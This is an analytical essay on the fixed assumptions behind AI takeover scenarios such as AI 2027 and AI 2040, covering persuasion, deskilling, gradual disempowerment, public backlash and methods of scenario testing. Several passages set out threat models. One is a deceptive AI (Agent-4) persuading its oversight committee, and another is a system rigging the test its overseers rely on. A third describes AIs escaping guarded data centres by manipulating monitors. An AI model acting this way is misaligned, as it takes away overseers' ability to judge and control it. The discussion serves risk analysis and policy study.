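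In the experiments on opinion, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Suppose the six committee members who vote against Agent-4 in the slowdown ending were equally open to persuasion. Two of them would have to switch to reverse the result. If each decided independently, the chance of at least two switching would be 87 per cent with the AI and 44 to 66 per cent with a human advocate. Real committee members would know more, have more at stake and hear the other side, so the true figures would probably be lower. The effect fades after some months, but that wouldn't help the members, because they vote within weeks and an adviser they consult every day can repeat its case.

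### Losing skills

Overseers who stop trusting an AI have to judge it without its help, which is when lost skills matter most. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

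This was an observational study, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors were much busier. Detection in the examinations with AI was 25.3 per cent, also below the earlier level. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain that, but heavier workloads or different patients might.

Randomised studies give firmer evidence, but it concerns learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary-school students AI access during mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and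 Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one.

None of these studies followed people who had relied on AI for years or tested people who supervise AI. They suggest that experts may get worse at work they hand over, and that beginners may never learn it. A company could lose good reviewers either way, but the loss would be harder to fix if new recruits had never learned to read code closely than if experienced staff needed practice.

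Even a modest loss of skill could matter. If three reviewers examine a system independently and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a hidden flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5 per cent. If each became about a fifth less likely to notice it, the proportional fall in the Polish study, the chance that all three miss it would rise to 22 per cent.

In *AI 2027*, most of OpenBrain's researchers can't contribute anything useful by June 2027 because the AI has become so good. The scenario doesn't describe their own skills declining. If they also declined, the researchers would be less able to tell whether Agent-4's work was sound, and the danger would be greater than the scenario assumes. Companies could counteract such a decline by making staff practise without AI.

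### Judging better with AI

AI can also improve people's judgement. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) asked 991 people, who could consult an AI assistant, to forecast six events. Those with either of two advanced assistants were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. One of the advanced assistants helped even though the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. Participants may have benefited from thinking a question through with an AI even when its advice was flawed. However, one unusual question strongly affected the results, and without it the other advanced assistant had a clear advantage over the flawed one.

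AI forecasting has since improved. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. He thinks researchers still need to find out how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Overseers need conditional forecasts because they want to know what will happen if they keep a system running and if they stop it.

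AI can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of their own openly persuasive conversation. But researchers have used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories too. Whether such conversations make the public better informed depends on who instructs the AI and how accurate it is.

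Evidence on fact-checking is less encouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with fact-checks written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but on average its fact-checks didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it labelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less. The model is now several generations old. Newer ones would make fewer mistakes, but people might also be more likely to believe the mistakes they did make.

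A good AI adviser could serve as the overseer's test in the earlier example, where a pass lowers the chance that the system is deceptive from 30 to 12.5 per cent, but only if the adviser is independent of the system. If the system had secretly rigged the test to pass deceptive systems as often as honest ones, a pass would leave the chance at 30 per cent. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a slower version of this problem, in which people come to trust AI reasoning tools that then recommend themselves. People could then make very important decisions on subtly mistaken grounds, with no way to detect the error.

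### Cognitive enhancement

Some plans would enhance human intelligence before AI development continues. The AI Futures Project describes an alternative to its own plan in which frontier AI development halts indefinitely, and intelligence enhancement is one possible condition for resuming. More capable overseers might find flaws that today's researchers would miss, without having to trust an AI.

Enhancing human intelligence would take far longer than the other changes. The AI in the opinion experiments changed people's minds in a quarter of an hour, and detection in the Polish centres fell within three months. A child born in 2026 after genetic selection for intelligence would be only 14 in 2040. Existing stimulants work quickly but do little for healthy adults' reasoning. A scenario with a short takeoff can therefore reasonably hold human intelligence fixed, but the same reasoning doesn't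 justify holding people's skills or susceptibility to persuasion fixed. A scenario with a halt lasting decades would need to account for enhancement, because the people overseeing the halt might be quite different from today's.

### What *AI 2040* proposes

*AI 2040* recommends limiting how persuasive AI systems may be. In the AI Futures Project's list of further work, Larsen admits that the team was not very concrete about how this would work. Someone would have to write standards for what AI may do, and he finds it hard to say how "helping someone learn new things" differs from convincing them that you are right.

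In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaded people largely by giving them information, and people's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A regulator therefore couldn't separate teaching from persuasion by asking users whether they had learned something. Limits on the length and speed of replies would be easier to enforce, and in the experiments they removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters. But they would also make AI less useful for honest explanation, including the conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

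The plan also relies on AI to improve public reasoning. Astral Codex Ten, discussing the forecasters and advisers in *AI 2040*, describes a hope that trustworthy AIs could "assert convincingly" which policies would go well and which would lead to disaster. The plan thus needs AI that can convince voters of true things, while other rules stop AI from being too convincing. The AI Futures Project lists its supplement on public reasoning under "speculative analysis".

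Other tools could help people judge arguments for themselves. Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes software that would underline misleading statistics, selective quotations and emotionally loaded language as people read, with sources for each objection. Readers could check these objections more easily than a general assurance that an adviser is trustworthy, but a reader who never opened the sources would still be relying on the AI's judgement.

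*AI 2040* depends less on overseers judging whether a system is sincere. According to Astral Codex Ten, developers keep the AIs in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Developers also test the AIs to check that they aren't good enough at manipulating people to escape. The connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades.

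That last precaution does almost nothing against persuasion, because text takes up so little space. If copying a one-terabyte model took 30 years, the same connection could carry all the AI's replies in a typical conversation from the opinion experiments in about ten seconds. The people monitoring the AI would need separate protection. They could, for instance, read another AI's short summary of a suspicious message instead of the message itself, but they would then have to trust the AI that wrote the summary.

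## Gradual scenarios and the public reaction they leave out

In *AI 2027*, a few officials could still prevent the catastrophe if they saw through one deceptive system. Gradual scenarios have no such moment, and people as a whole can lose control of their future even if every AI system does what its owner wants. These scenarios also let much more of society change, since companies, governments and culture reorganise around AI. But Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that they still hold fixed how people respond once they notice what is happening.

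### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) begins with two reasons why institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and institutions can't work without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need somebody to pass them on. This dependence gives people influence that is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this influence even if AI improves steadily and no system ever tries to seize power.

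In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. A café sells coffee to people because they have money, and most of them earn that money by working. If AI does the work instead, workers lose that income, and businesses shift to serving whoever still has money. A company that insists on human decisions will lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI decide. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers even more reason to use AI.

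A gradual scenario could end with people still rich by today's standards but directing an ever smaller part of the economy. In the worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could no longer afford necessities.

Culture has so far depended on people too. An idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a lasting idea can be. That limit weakens once AI can write, spread and select ideas by itself. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it lasted partly because AI systems reproduce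 it easily.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of the elite and the military and need little from everyone else. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also automated its security forces, it would no longer depend on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order.

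Losses in one area then weaken the defences in the others. Displaced workers could ask the state for an income, but they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Voters could ask the state to control harmful AI content, but this would give the state more power over what they read and believe. Companies that profit from automation could spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising for more automation. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making each AI system obey its owner is not enough, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

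### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Her example is set in 2040 and combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Basic income has fallen short because of political obstacles and because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it.

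An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents crashes markets and sets off riots. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate on repairs, and regional conflicts then grow into larger wars. Institutions in this scenario stop working, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* they may work very well but no longer serve human purposes.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of the disrupted economies recovered within a few years.

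### Jedlička's mechanisms

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, published his criticism in August 2026. He credits both accounts with bringing society into the study of AI risk. But he argues that they extend present trends while holding present attitudes fixed, and that they include only reinforcing feedback, in which each response makes the danger worse. He expects people to interpret what AI is doing to them, organise and fight over it.

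Interpretation matters because people act on what they believe. In the sociologist Robert Merton's example, customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Jedlička applies this to redundancies, arguing that whether the public blames AI for them matters more for politics than whether AI caused them.

Beliefs have more effect once organisations turn them into shared goals. Jedlička recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811–12, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, and he thinks they may organise better than those earlier workers did. He also expects a counter-movement, because employees and suppliers of AI companies would have good reason to defend the industry. They might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" opposed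 to "anti-AI radicals".

His historical cases show that people resist, but they are poor evidence that resistance works, since he concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Nuclear power in Germany supports his argument better. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 after decades of protest. France and China kept theirs, so the protest movement changed German policy but did not stop the technology elsewhere.

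Jedlička expects countries to respond differently to AI as well. He thinks the European Union's welfare states may absorb job losses with less conflict, while the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI and what people hear about it. In the United States, by contrast, the federal government has relied more on voluntary rules.

Early choices can also be hard to reverse, as with the railway track width that Britain's Gauge Act made standard in 1846. For AI, one such choice is whether companies release their models' weights. Once thousands of people have the weights, no later movement can recall every copy, so a public that reacts two years earlier may have options that a larger and angrier public would lack.

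The last two mechanisms are psychological. People form attachments to responsive companions, including artificial ones. Jedlička cites a 2026 study in which children bonded within days with home robots that could not speak, and took comfort from them when their mothers were away. But people who feel something is taking away their freedom often try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance. So someone in one family might become a loyal defender of the same AI carer or tutor that turns someone in another family into a lifelong opponent.

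### Why unrest is hard to predict

Jedlička accepts that nobody can predict when such conflicts would break out. One reason comes from a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. In his example, each of 100 people will join a protest once enough others have joined. The first needs nobody, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are protesting.

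Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, the first will protest alone, the second will join once one other person is protesting, the third once two are, and so on. Everyone ends up protesting. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, the first protests alone and nobody follows. This change raises the average number of others that people need from 49.5 to only 49.51, a difference no survey could detect. A small protest in one year is therefore weak evidence about the next, and a scenario writer who wants to portray the public realistically has to allow for long periods of calm and sudden outbreaks.

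### A social break before the technological one

Writers on AI use "singularity" for a technological threshold, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, and usually assume that social upheaval comes with it or after it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society that people cause because they expect that threshold, whether or not it ever arrives. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or a delayed law doesn't qualify. It could prevent advanced AI altogether or speed it up.

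The concept's weak point is that it doesn't specify how large a change of direction has to be to count as a break, so nobody could say that the prediction had failed. On a loose reading, the break has already happened, since investors are paying for data centres because of what they expect AI to become. *AI 2027* would contain one too, because China's leadership begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 for fear of losing a race to general AI. On a strict reading, nothing so far would count.

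Jedlička gives no probabilities and says his framework is not a complete predictive model. He also acknowledges that a failed revolt could strengthen existing power holders for decades, and that takeover attempts might occur regardless of public debate. Adding public reaction to a gradual scenario therefore widens the range of outcomes. It lowers the estimated risk only if public opposition tends to produce restraint rather than repression, civil conflict or a faster race.

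### Whether the two accounts leave resistance out

Kulveit and colleagues published 19 months before Jedlička, but they anticipate his objection. In their paper's summary, they ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". In the rest of the paper, they give reasons to expect each form of resistance to weaken.

| Form of resistance | Why Kulveit and colleagues expect it to weaken |
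|---|---|
| Strikes and boycotts | Employers can use AI instead of strikers, and people without wages have less spending to withhold |
| Elections | Politicians increasingly rely on AI to advise them and draft laws, and the state has less need of voters' taxes |
| Protest and revolution | AI surveillance could let the state predict and stop unrest before it grows |
| Rules and taxes that limit AI | The more money the rules cost companies, the more reason companies have to get round them |
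| Cultural norms against AI | AI changes culture faster than people learn which influences to distrust |

Jedlička is therefore wrong that the paper includes only feedback that reinforces the danger. It considers most of the dampening responses he has in mind and argues that they will fail. He partly acknowledges this when he notes that the paper mentions revolution and assumes an automated security force would prevent it.

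His criticism is fairer when applied to Kasirzadeh. In her scenario, citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and the riots after the blackout deepen the collapse. Her diagram allows for temporary recoveries, and in a footnote she leaves open when dampening feedback can no longer contain a crisis. But no protest, strike or election in the 2040 story improves the situation.

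What Kulveit and colleagues leave out is mainly the period in between. Their reasons for expecting resistance to fail are convincing once AI has replaced most workers, soldiers and officials. Earlier on, many people would have lost something to AI while the economy still needed most of the others. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the economy still needs a share s of its workers, that their leverage is proportional to s, and that public anger is proportional to the share whom AI has displaced, 1 − s. Multiplying the two gives the political pressure:

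pressure = s(1 − s)

The pressure is 0.09 when AI has displaced a tenth of workers, peaks at 0.25 when it has displaced half, and falls back to 0.09 when it has displaced nine-tenths. Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe the end of this curve, and Jedlička describes the middle. If the middle lasted ten years, Americans would vote in at least two presidential elections while they still had considerable leverage, but they might not vote in any if it lasted only one.

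Kulveit and colleagues seem to accept that timing matters. They describe rules limiting AI as stopgaps that could allow time to develop better solutions, and they conclude that it is still possible to intervene.

The two sides also disagree about whether a country can choose a different path. Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios assume much the same transition everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues do consider countries that limit AI, but fear that the most powerful economies would then be those where people had lost the most influence. How serious this is depends on how much growth a cautious country gives up. Economists expect growth of 2.5 per cent a year without rapid AI progress and 3.5 per cent with it. At those rates, a rival that started at the same size as the cautious country would be 21 per cent larger after 20 years, a gap the cautious country could accept. If the rival grew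 by 10 per cent a year instead, it would be about four times as large, and caution would be much harder to sustain.

### Public opposition in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, but the protest has no effect on later events. By July 2027, 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove. In the same month, 10 per cent of Americans, most of them young, consider an AI "a close friend". That would be more than 30 million people with a personal reason to object if the government shut their AI down, but the scenario gives them no political role either. Public anger first affects a major decision in October, after the leak.

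Several readers objected to how little the public reacts in the scenario. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought that people would be more alarmed by AI systems that can hack on their own. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied in spring 2025 that they stood by their forecast, in which only 4 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027. They expected the most frightening abilities to stay secret. They also pointed out that it is hard for an issue to reach a high percentage in the Gallup poll they used, where climate change had reached only 1 per cent the month before.

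Gallup (2026) asks people to name the main problem themselves instead of choosing from a list, so someone who is very worried about AI but answers with the cost of living doesn't count towards AI's share. A low figure therefore shows that few people rank AI first, but the others might still object to what AI companies do. A leak or an accident could also make AI the first concern of the many people who now rank it second.

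Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made a more general objection: he expects AI progress to slow as AI becomes more important, partly because of a public backlash. Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that this effect is real, but replied that most development in their scenario happens in private, before society has felt much of it. Leicht had anticipated this reply, arguing that investors and governments would keep supporting AI only if companies released successful products, and that those products would make the public notice. Kokotajlo and colleagues think private demonstrations could keep investors paying for about a year, which is long enough for their takeoff. This defence would be much weaker for a takeoff that lasted three years.

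*AI 2027* leaves out major unrest because the team treated it, like the other shocks it omitted, as less than 50% likely. The public in the scenario stays calm partly because of how the team chose events.

Other critics thought the scenario made the public too hostile. Max Harms, the MIRI researcher who called it unrealistically smooth, expected AI companies to be more popular than OpenBrain is in the scenario and the public to take AI less seriously. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that OpenAI's net approval was already −24.

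### Public opposition so far

Opposition to AI was already broad in 2025, though not very active. In a Pew survey that year, half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and a tenth felt more excited than concerned. Organised opposition is much smaller. Jedlička lists hunger strikes against the development of more powerful AI, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which won limits on how studios use AI. Writing in August 2026, he judged such protests too small to stop the spread of AI, but thought they might grow if they joined with other grievances.

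The screenwriters' strike supports his argument best. The writers had a union, their employers still needed them, and they won a specific concession. They were in the middle of the curve, where people have both a grievance and leverage. However, the strike changed how one industry uses AI without slowing the development of more capable systems.

Local opposition affects development more directly than a march in Washington, which has to persuade politicians to act. Companies need data centres to train large models, and a county can delay construction by refusing a permit. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. The opponents often object to noise, water use and electricity bills, and many may have no view on takeover. The effect on AI as a whole may still be small,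 since developers can build a delayed project later or move a blocked one to another county.

These events fit *AI 2027* reasonably well up to its protest, but they don't show whether the scenario is right about what comes next. A public that dislikes AI but ranks other problems higher is consistent with the passive public that the scenario describes in early 2027. It is also consistent with the large conflicts that Jedlička expects, because in a threshold model the months before an outbreak look much like any others.

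### How a scenario can change what it describes

A scenario can itself affect how people react. If a warning persuades people to act, the predicted disaster becomes less likely, and if it persuades rivals to race, the disaster may become more likely. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 40 per cent if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough caution to remove half a point of risk. If p is the forecast, the actual risk is

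risk = 0.4 − 0.5p

Suppose the risk is 40 per cent without a forecast, and each point of forecast lowers it by half a point. Publishing a forecast of 40 per cent then lowers the risk to 20 per cent, so the forecast is too high, while publishing 20 per cent leaves the risk at 30 per cent. Only a forecast of 26.7 per cent matches the resulting risk. Warnings can also raise the risk by frightening governments into racing. If the risk started at 20 per cent and each point of forecast added half a point, a forecast of 40 per cent would raise the risk to 40 per cent.

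*AI 2027* says in a footnote that its authors aren't trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the events won't happen. But a scenario can influence people in ways its authors don't intend, and this one had a large audience. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks, and Rodriguez and Cox later put its readership in the millions. Chinese news outlets, forums and video channels also discussed it, so a story about an arms race reached people on both sides of that race.

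The scenario's most discussed reader is Vice President Vance, who told Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read it. Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025) dates the interview to 21 May, about seven weeks after the scenario was published. SE Gyges argues that officials who must choose between a pause and beating China will always reject the pause. On this view, a story that spends so many pages on the Chinese threat encourages racing, whatever its authors want. The claim that it encouraged caution rests on Vance not having ruled out a pause.

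Vance's answer is weak evidence for either claim, because he might well have given it without reading the scenario. Government decisions are no better evidence. President Trump revoked the safety-testing order more than two months before the scenario came out. The White House became more cautious in 2026, but only after Mythos, which explains the change better than a scenario published a year earlier.

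Vance has also drawn on sources that have little to do with forecasting. When Pope Leo warned in an encyclical that AI could lead to "new forms of slavery", Vance called what he had read of it "very profound", according to *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*. In September 2026, when a Christian podcaster asked him about the end times, he spoke of a "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts his tone with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. Vance's remarks fit Jedlička's point that people interpret AI through their existing beliefs, including religious ones. They also make it harder to isolate the effect of any one text on him.

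A scenario can lose influence if events fall behind its dates. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry when the forecast moved later, and adds that "we have been building our world around a fantasy". "Postponed" overstates the change, because the team's median estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. But an official who took the title as the predicted date may trust the next warning less, even if the danger is as great as before.

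## How scenario writers can find and test their fixed assumptions

Military planners and intelligence analysts used methods for finding hidden assumptions long before anyone wrote a scenario about AI takeover. Some of these methods start from a finished plan or forecast. In others, writers combine assumptions before they have a story, or people play the governments and companies that a story would otherwise leave unchanged. None of the methods finds every assumption, and there is little evidence that most of them improve judgement.

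### Checking a finished plan or forecast

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Planners first list the assumptions behind a written plan. They then select the load-bearing assumptions that are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the period the plan covers. For each one, they choose signposts (events that would warn them the assumption is weakening), shaping actions to help the assumption hold, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

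*AI 2040* depends on the assumption that every American administration keeps to the deal with China, and that assumption could fail. A leading presidential candidate who promises to abandon the deal would be a warning sign. Congress could make it harder for one President to leave the deal by writing it into law. Larsen's idea of limiting computing power itself is a hedge against the deal's collapse.

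Finding fixed assumptions is the hardest step, since authors rarely notice what they take for granted. One of Dewar's techniques is to search the text for words such as "will" and "must", which often mark something the planners expect but can't control. This search can't find omissions, such as the 2028 election, which the race ending of *AI 2027* never mentions. An analyst can catch more by asking who could have prevented each important event.

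Intelligence analysts use a quicker method, the key assumptions check, which the CIA described in a 2009 handbook. They write down their current conclusion and every premise it needs, stated or not. They then ask why each premise must be true and what would make it false. The handbook's example is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when investigators assumed the sniper was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The snipers were two Black men in a blue car. A check might have shown the police how little evidence they had for the van, though it would not have identified the snipers.

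People tend to overestimate how complete such lists are. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments in which people saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how often each was the cause. People whose diagram left out several of the main causes should have put nearly half of all failures under "all other problems", but they put only about 14 per cent there. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. A scenario's list of assumptions could mislead its readers in the same way.

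Direct tests of the intelligence methods are rare. A RAND review in 2016 found that American agencies did not systematically evaluate whether their structured techniques worked. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues tested a related technique, in which analysts compare the evidence for competing explanations. Analysts trained in it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. Averaging several analysts' judgements improved accuracy considerably. This doesn't show that the key assumptions check fails, but being orderly doesn't guarantee that a technique works. The averaging result suggests having several people list a scenario's assumptions separately before they compare notes.

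### Combining assumptions before writing

In morphological analysis, writers list the parts of the world that matter, give each a few possible states, and form every combination. They then discard the combinations that make no sense and write stories for some of the rest. CFG used this method for *Advanced AI possible futures*, which it worked on from August 2024 to April 2025.

The team began with 25 parameters and kept nine, each either true or false. One was whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast. Another was whether one developer was at least a year ahead of its competitors. A third was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, had agreed on binding limits. Nine such parameters give 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

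CFG then removed combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers. Strictly applying the four rules it describes would leave 210 combinations. The team sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups, and the published set has five core scenarios with two endings each. The core scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly and whether one actor dominates its development. Each scenario has a section on its assumptions.

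Outside experts found at least one assumption that CFG had to change. CFG had expected an arms race to end in acute conflict. After the experts described a long stand-off between wary powers, it wrote one ending for each possibility. The 20 experts came from universities, civil society and government. CFG left out people who worked directly for AI companies to stay independent of commercial interests, but such people might have noticed mistaken assumptions about how companies behave.

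The method can also remove responses that a scenario writer ought to examine. CFG wanted parameters that did not cause one another, so it dropped a public backlash, which it treated as a cause of other parameters, and a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment because of AI, which it treated as an effect. It defined the backlash as more than 70 per cent of Americans, Europeans and Chinese wanting to stop AI progress completely. CFG also dropped the possibility that half of Americans come to see AI as conscious.

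That avoids counting the same change twice, but it splits up feedback loops. Job losses could cause a backlash, which could lead to an international agreement, which could slow AI and save jobs. Only the agreement is among the nine. None of the nine concerns jobs, the legal status of AI or public reaction, so these can vary within CFG's stories, but changing them can't create a new story.

The rules for discarding combinations are assumptions too. CFG ruled out futures with an arms race but no automated AI research, because it thought AI would become a national security priority only if AI research were automated. Yet the White House treated Mythos as a security risk in 2026 because of its hacking capabilities. Another rule appears not to match CFG's explanation of it. CFG says it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, but the values it gives for the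 discarded pair describe futures in which the guardrails against misuse fail. Outsiders can find such problems only because CFG published its rules.

Considering more scenarios doesn't necessarily make people better forecasters. The political scientist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that when experts worked through many detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave often added up to well over 100 per cent. Each possibility had become easier to imagine, so each seemed more likely. CFG avoids this by giving no probabilities, but a government with a limited budget then has to decide for itself which scenario to prepare for first.

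### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, each participant plays a government, company or other actor and responds to events as that actor would. Organisers supply the opening situation and decide what follows from each move. Afterwards they have a record of responses that a single author might not have considered. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, other groups can run the exercise that the *AI 2027* team used, or have the team run it for them.

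Role-playing has better evidence behind it than the other methods. In a study published in 2002, Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, compared three ways of predicting decisions in six conflicts. People using their unaided judgement were right 28 per cent of the time, game theorists 37 per cent, and role-players 64 per cent. But those conflicts involved only a few parties and a handful of possible decisions. Nobody knows whether the advantage would hold in a game about superintelligence, where players have to imagine both the actors and the technology.

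A tabletop exercise also holds fixed every actor whom nobody plays. If the players include a President, a company's chief executive and a Chinese leader but no judge, the courts will probably do nothing unless the organisers remember them. Players also reason as people do today. Someone playing a senator in 2028 has not spent the previous two years taking advice from an AI, and may therefore judge Agent-4 more independently than a real senator would.

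### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed that anyone recommending an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

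The question about equilibrium helps writers find fixed assumptions, because many of these assumptions involve actors who have a reason to respond and don't. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, Congress passes only relief payments in an election year, although voters want AI to stop. This could still be right if the two parties can't agree or the President threatens a veto. The AI Futures Project accepts that actors sometimes miss opportunities through ignorance or poor coordination, but says a scenario should then state the reason.

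The team changed its own plan in this way while drafting *AI 2040*. It wanted America and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It then realised that a robust agreement would need ways to check compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist, so it added an urgent programme to develop it. This changed the advice as well as the plot, because governments would have to start that work years before signing anything.

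Scrutiny can also show that a policy misses the main problem. Suppose Congress had made AI developers strictly liable for harm before the events of *AI 2027*. The law might have prevented some risky releases. But OpenBrain would still have to choose between using a possibly misaligned Agent-4 and losing its lead to DeepCent, and the threat of a later lawsuit probably wouldn't determine its choice. The project acknowledges that liability may help in other futures. An advocate of liability should then write a scenario where it does, and ask how likely that scenario is and how much the original story had to change for the law to matter.

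A commenter objected that the equilibrium test assumes rational leaders, whereas President Trump's decisions on tariffs and export controls seem to follow ego or whim. This is a good objection to using the test as a forecast, because incentives show who is under pressure to respond but don't determine what that person will do. The test can also suggest a response that would take too long, so a writer should also check adjustment times.

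Passing the test proves little by itself. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should expect but which isn't enough to win the contract. An author can also make a proposal pass the test by choosing convenient responses. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan attracts China with access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions most likely to make a deal unacceptable in Washington. Because the authors stipulate that Washington makes good choices, writing the story could not test whether Washington would accept those terms.

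The project thinks people rarely apply this scrutiny because it might expose problems in their own proposals, and because scrutinizing a rival's proposal takes a lot of work for little reward. It also warns that perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario is becoming too attached to it. Psychologists have found that people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, so a writer who spends months on a story in which Congress does nothing could come to see that as the likely outcome. The project recommends writing several scenarios with different starting conditions, and adds that a one-page scenario is better than none.

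### The published assumptions of *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project publishes a supplement on the *AI 2040* site called *Plan A Assumptions*, along with analyses of rival plans, how the deal might break down, and takeoff speed. Three other supplements cover the economy and computing power. None has a title about American politics, the courts or public opinion, although Larsen considers domestic governance one of the most uncertain parts of the scenario.

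Larsen's list of further work shows how authors can tell readers which assumptions matter. In the scenario, the countries in the deal soon become confident that they can prevent the theft of AI models, and they resume development in January 2030. Larsen says the plan doesn't depend on that date, because the countries could remain paused for longer, but calls their ability to eventually agree on whether theft is possible "somewhat loadbearing". Showing that 2030 is too early would therefore correct only the timetable, but the plan itself has a problem if the countries could never agree.

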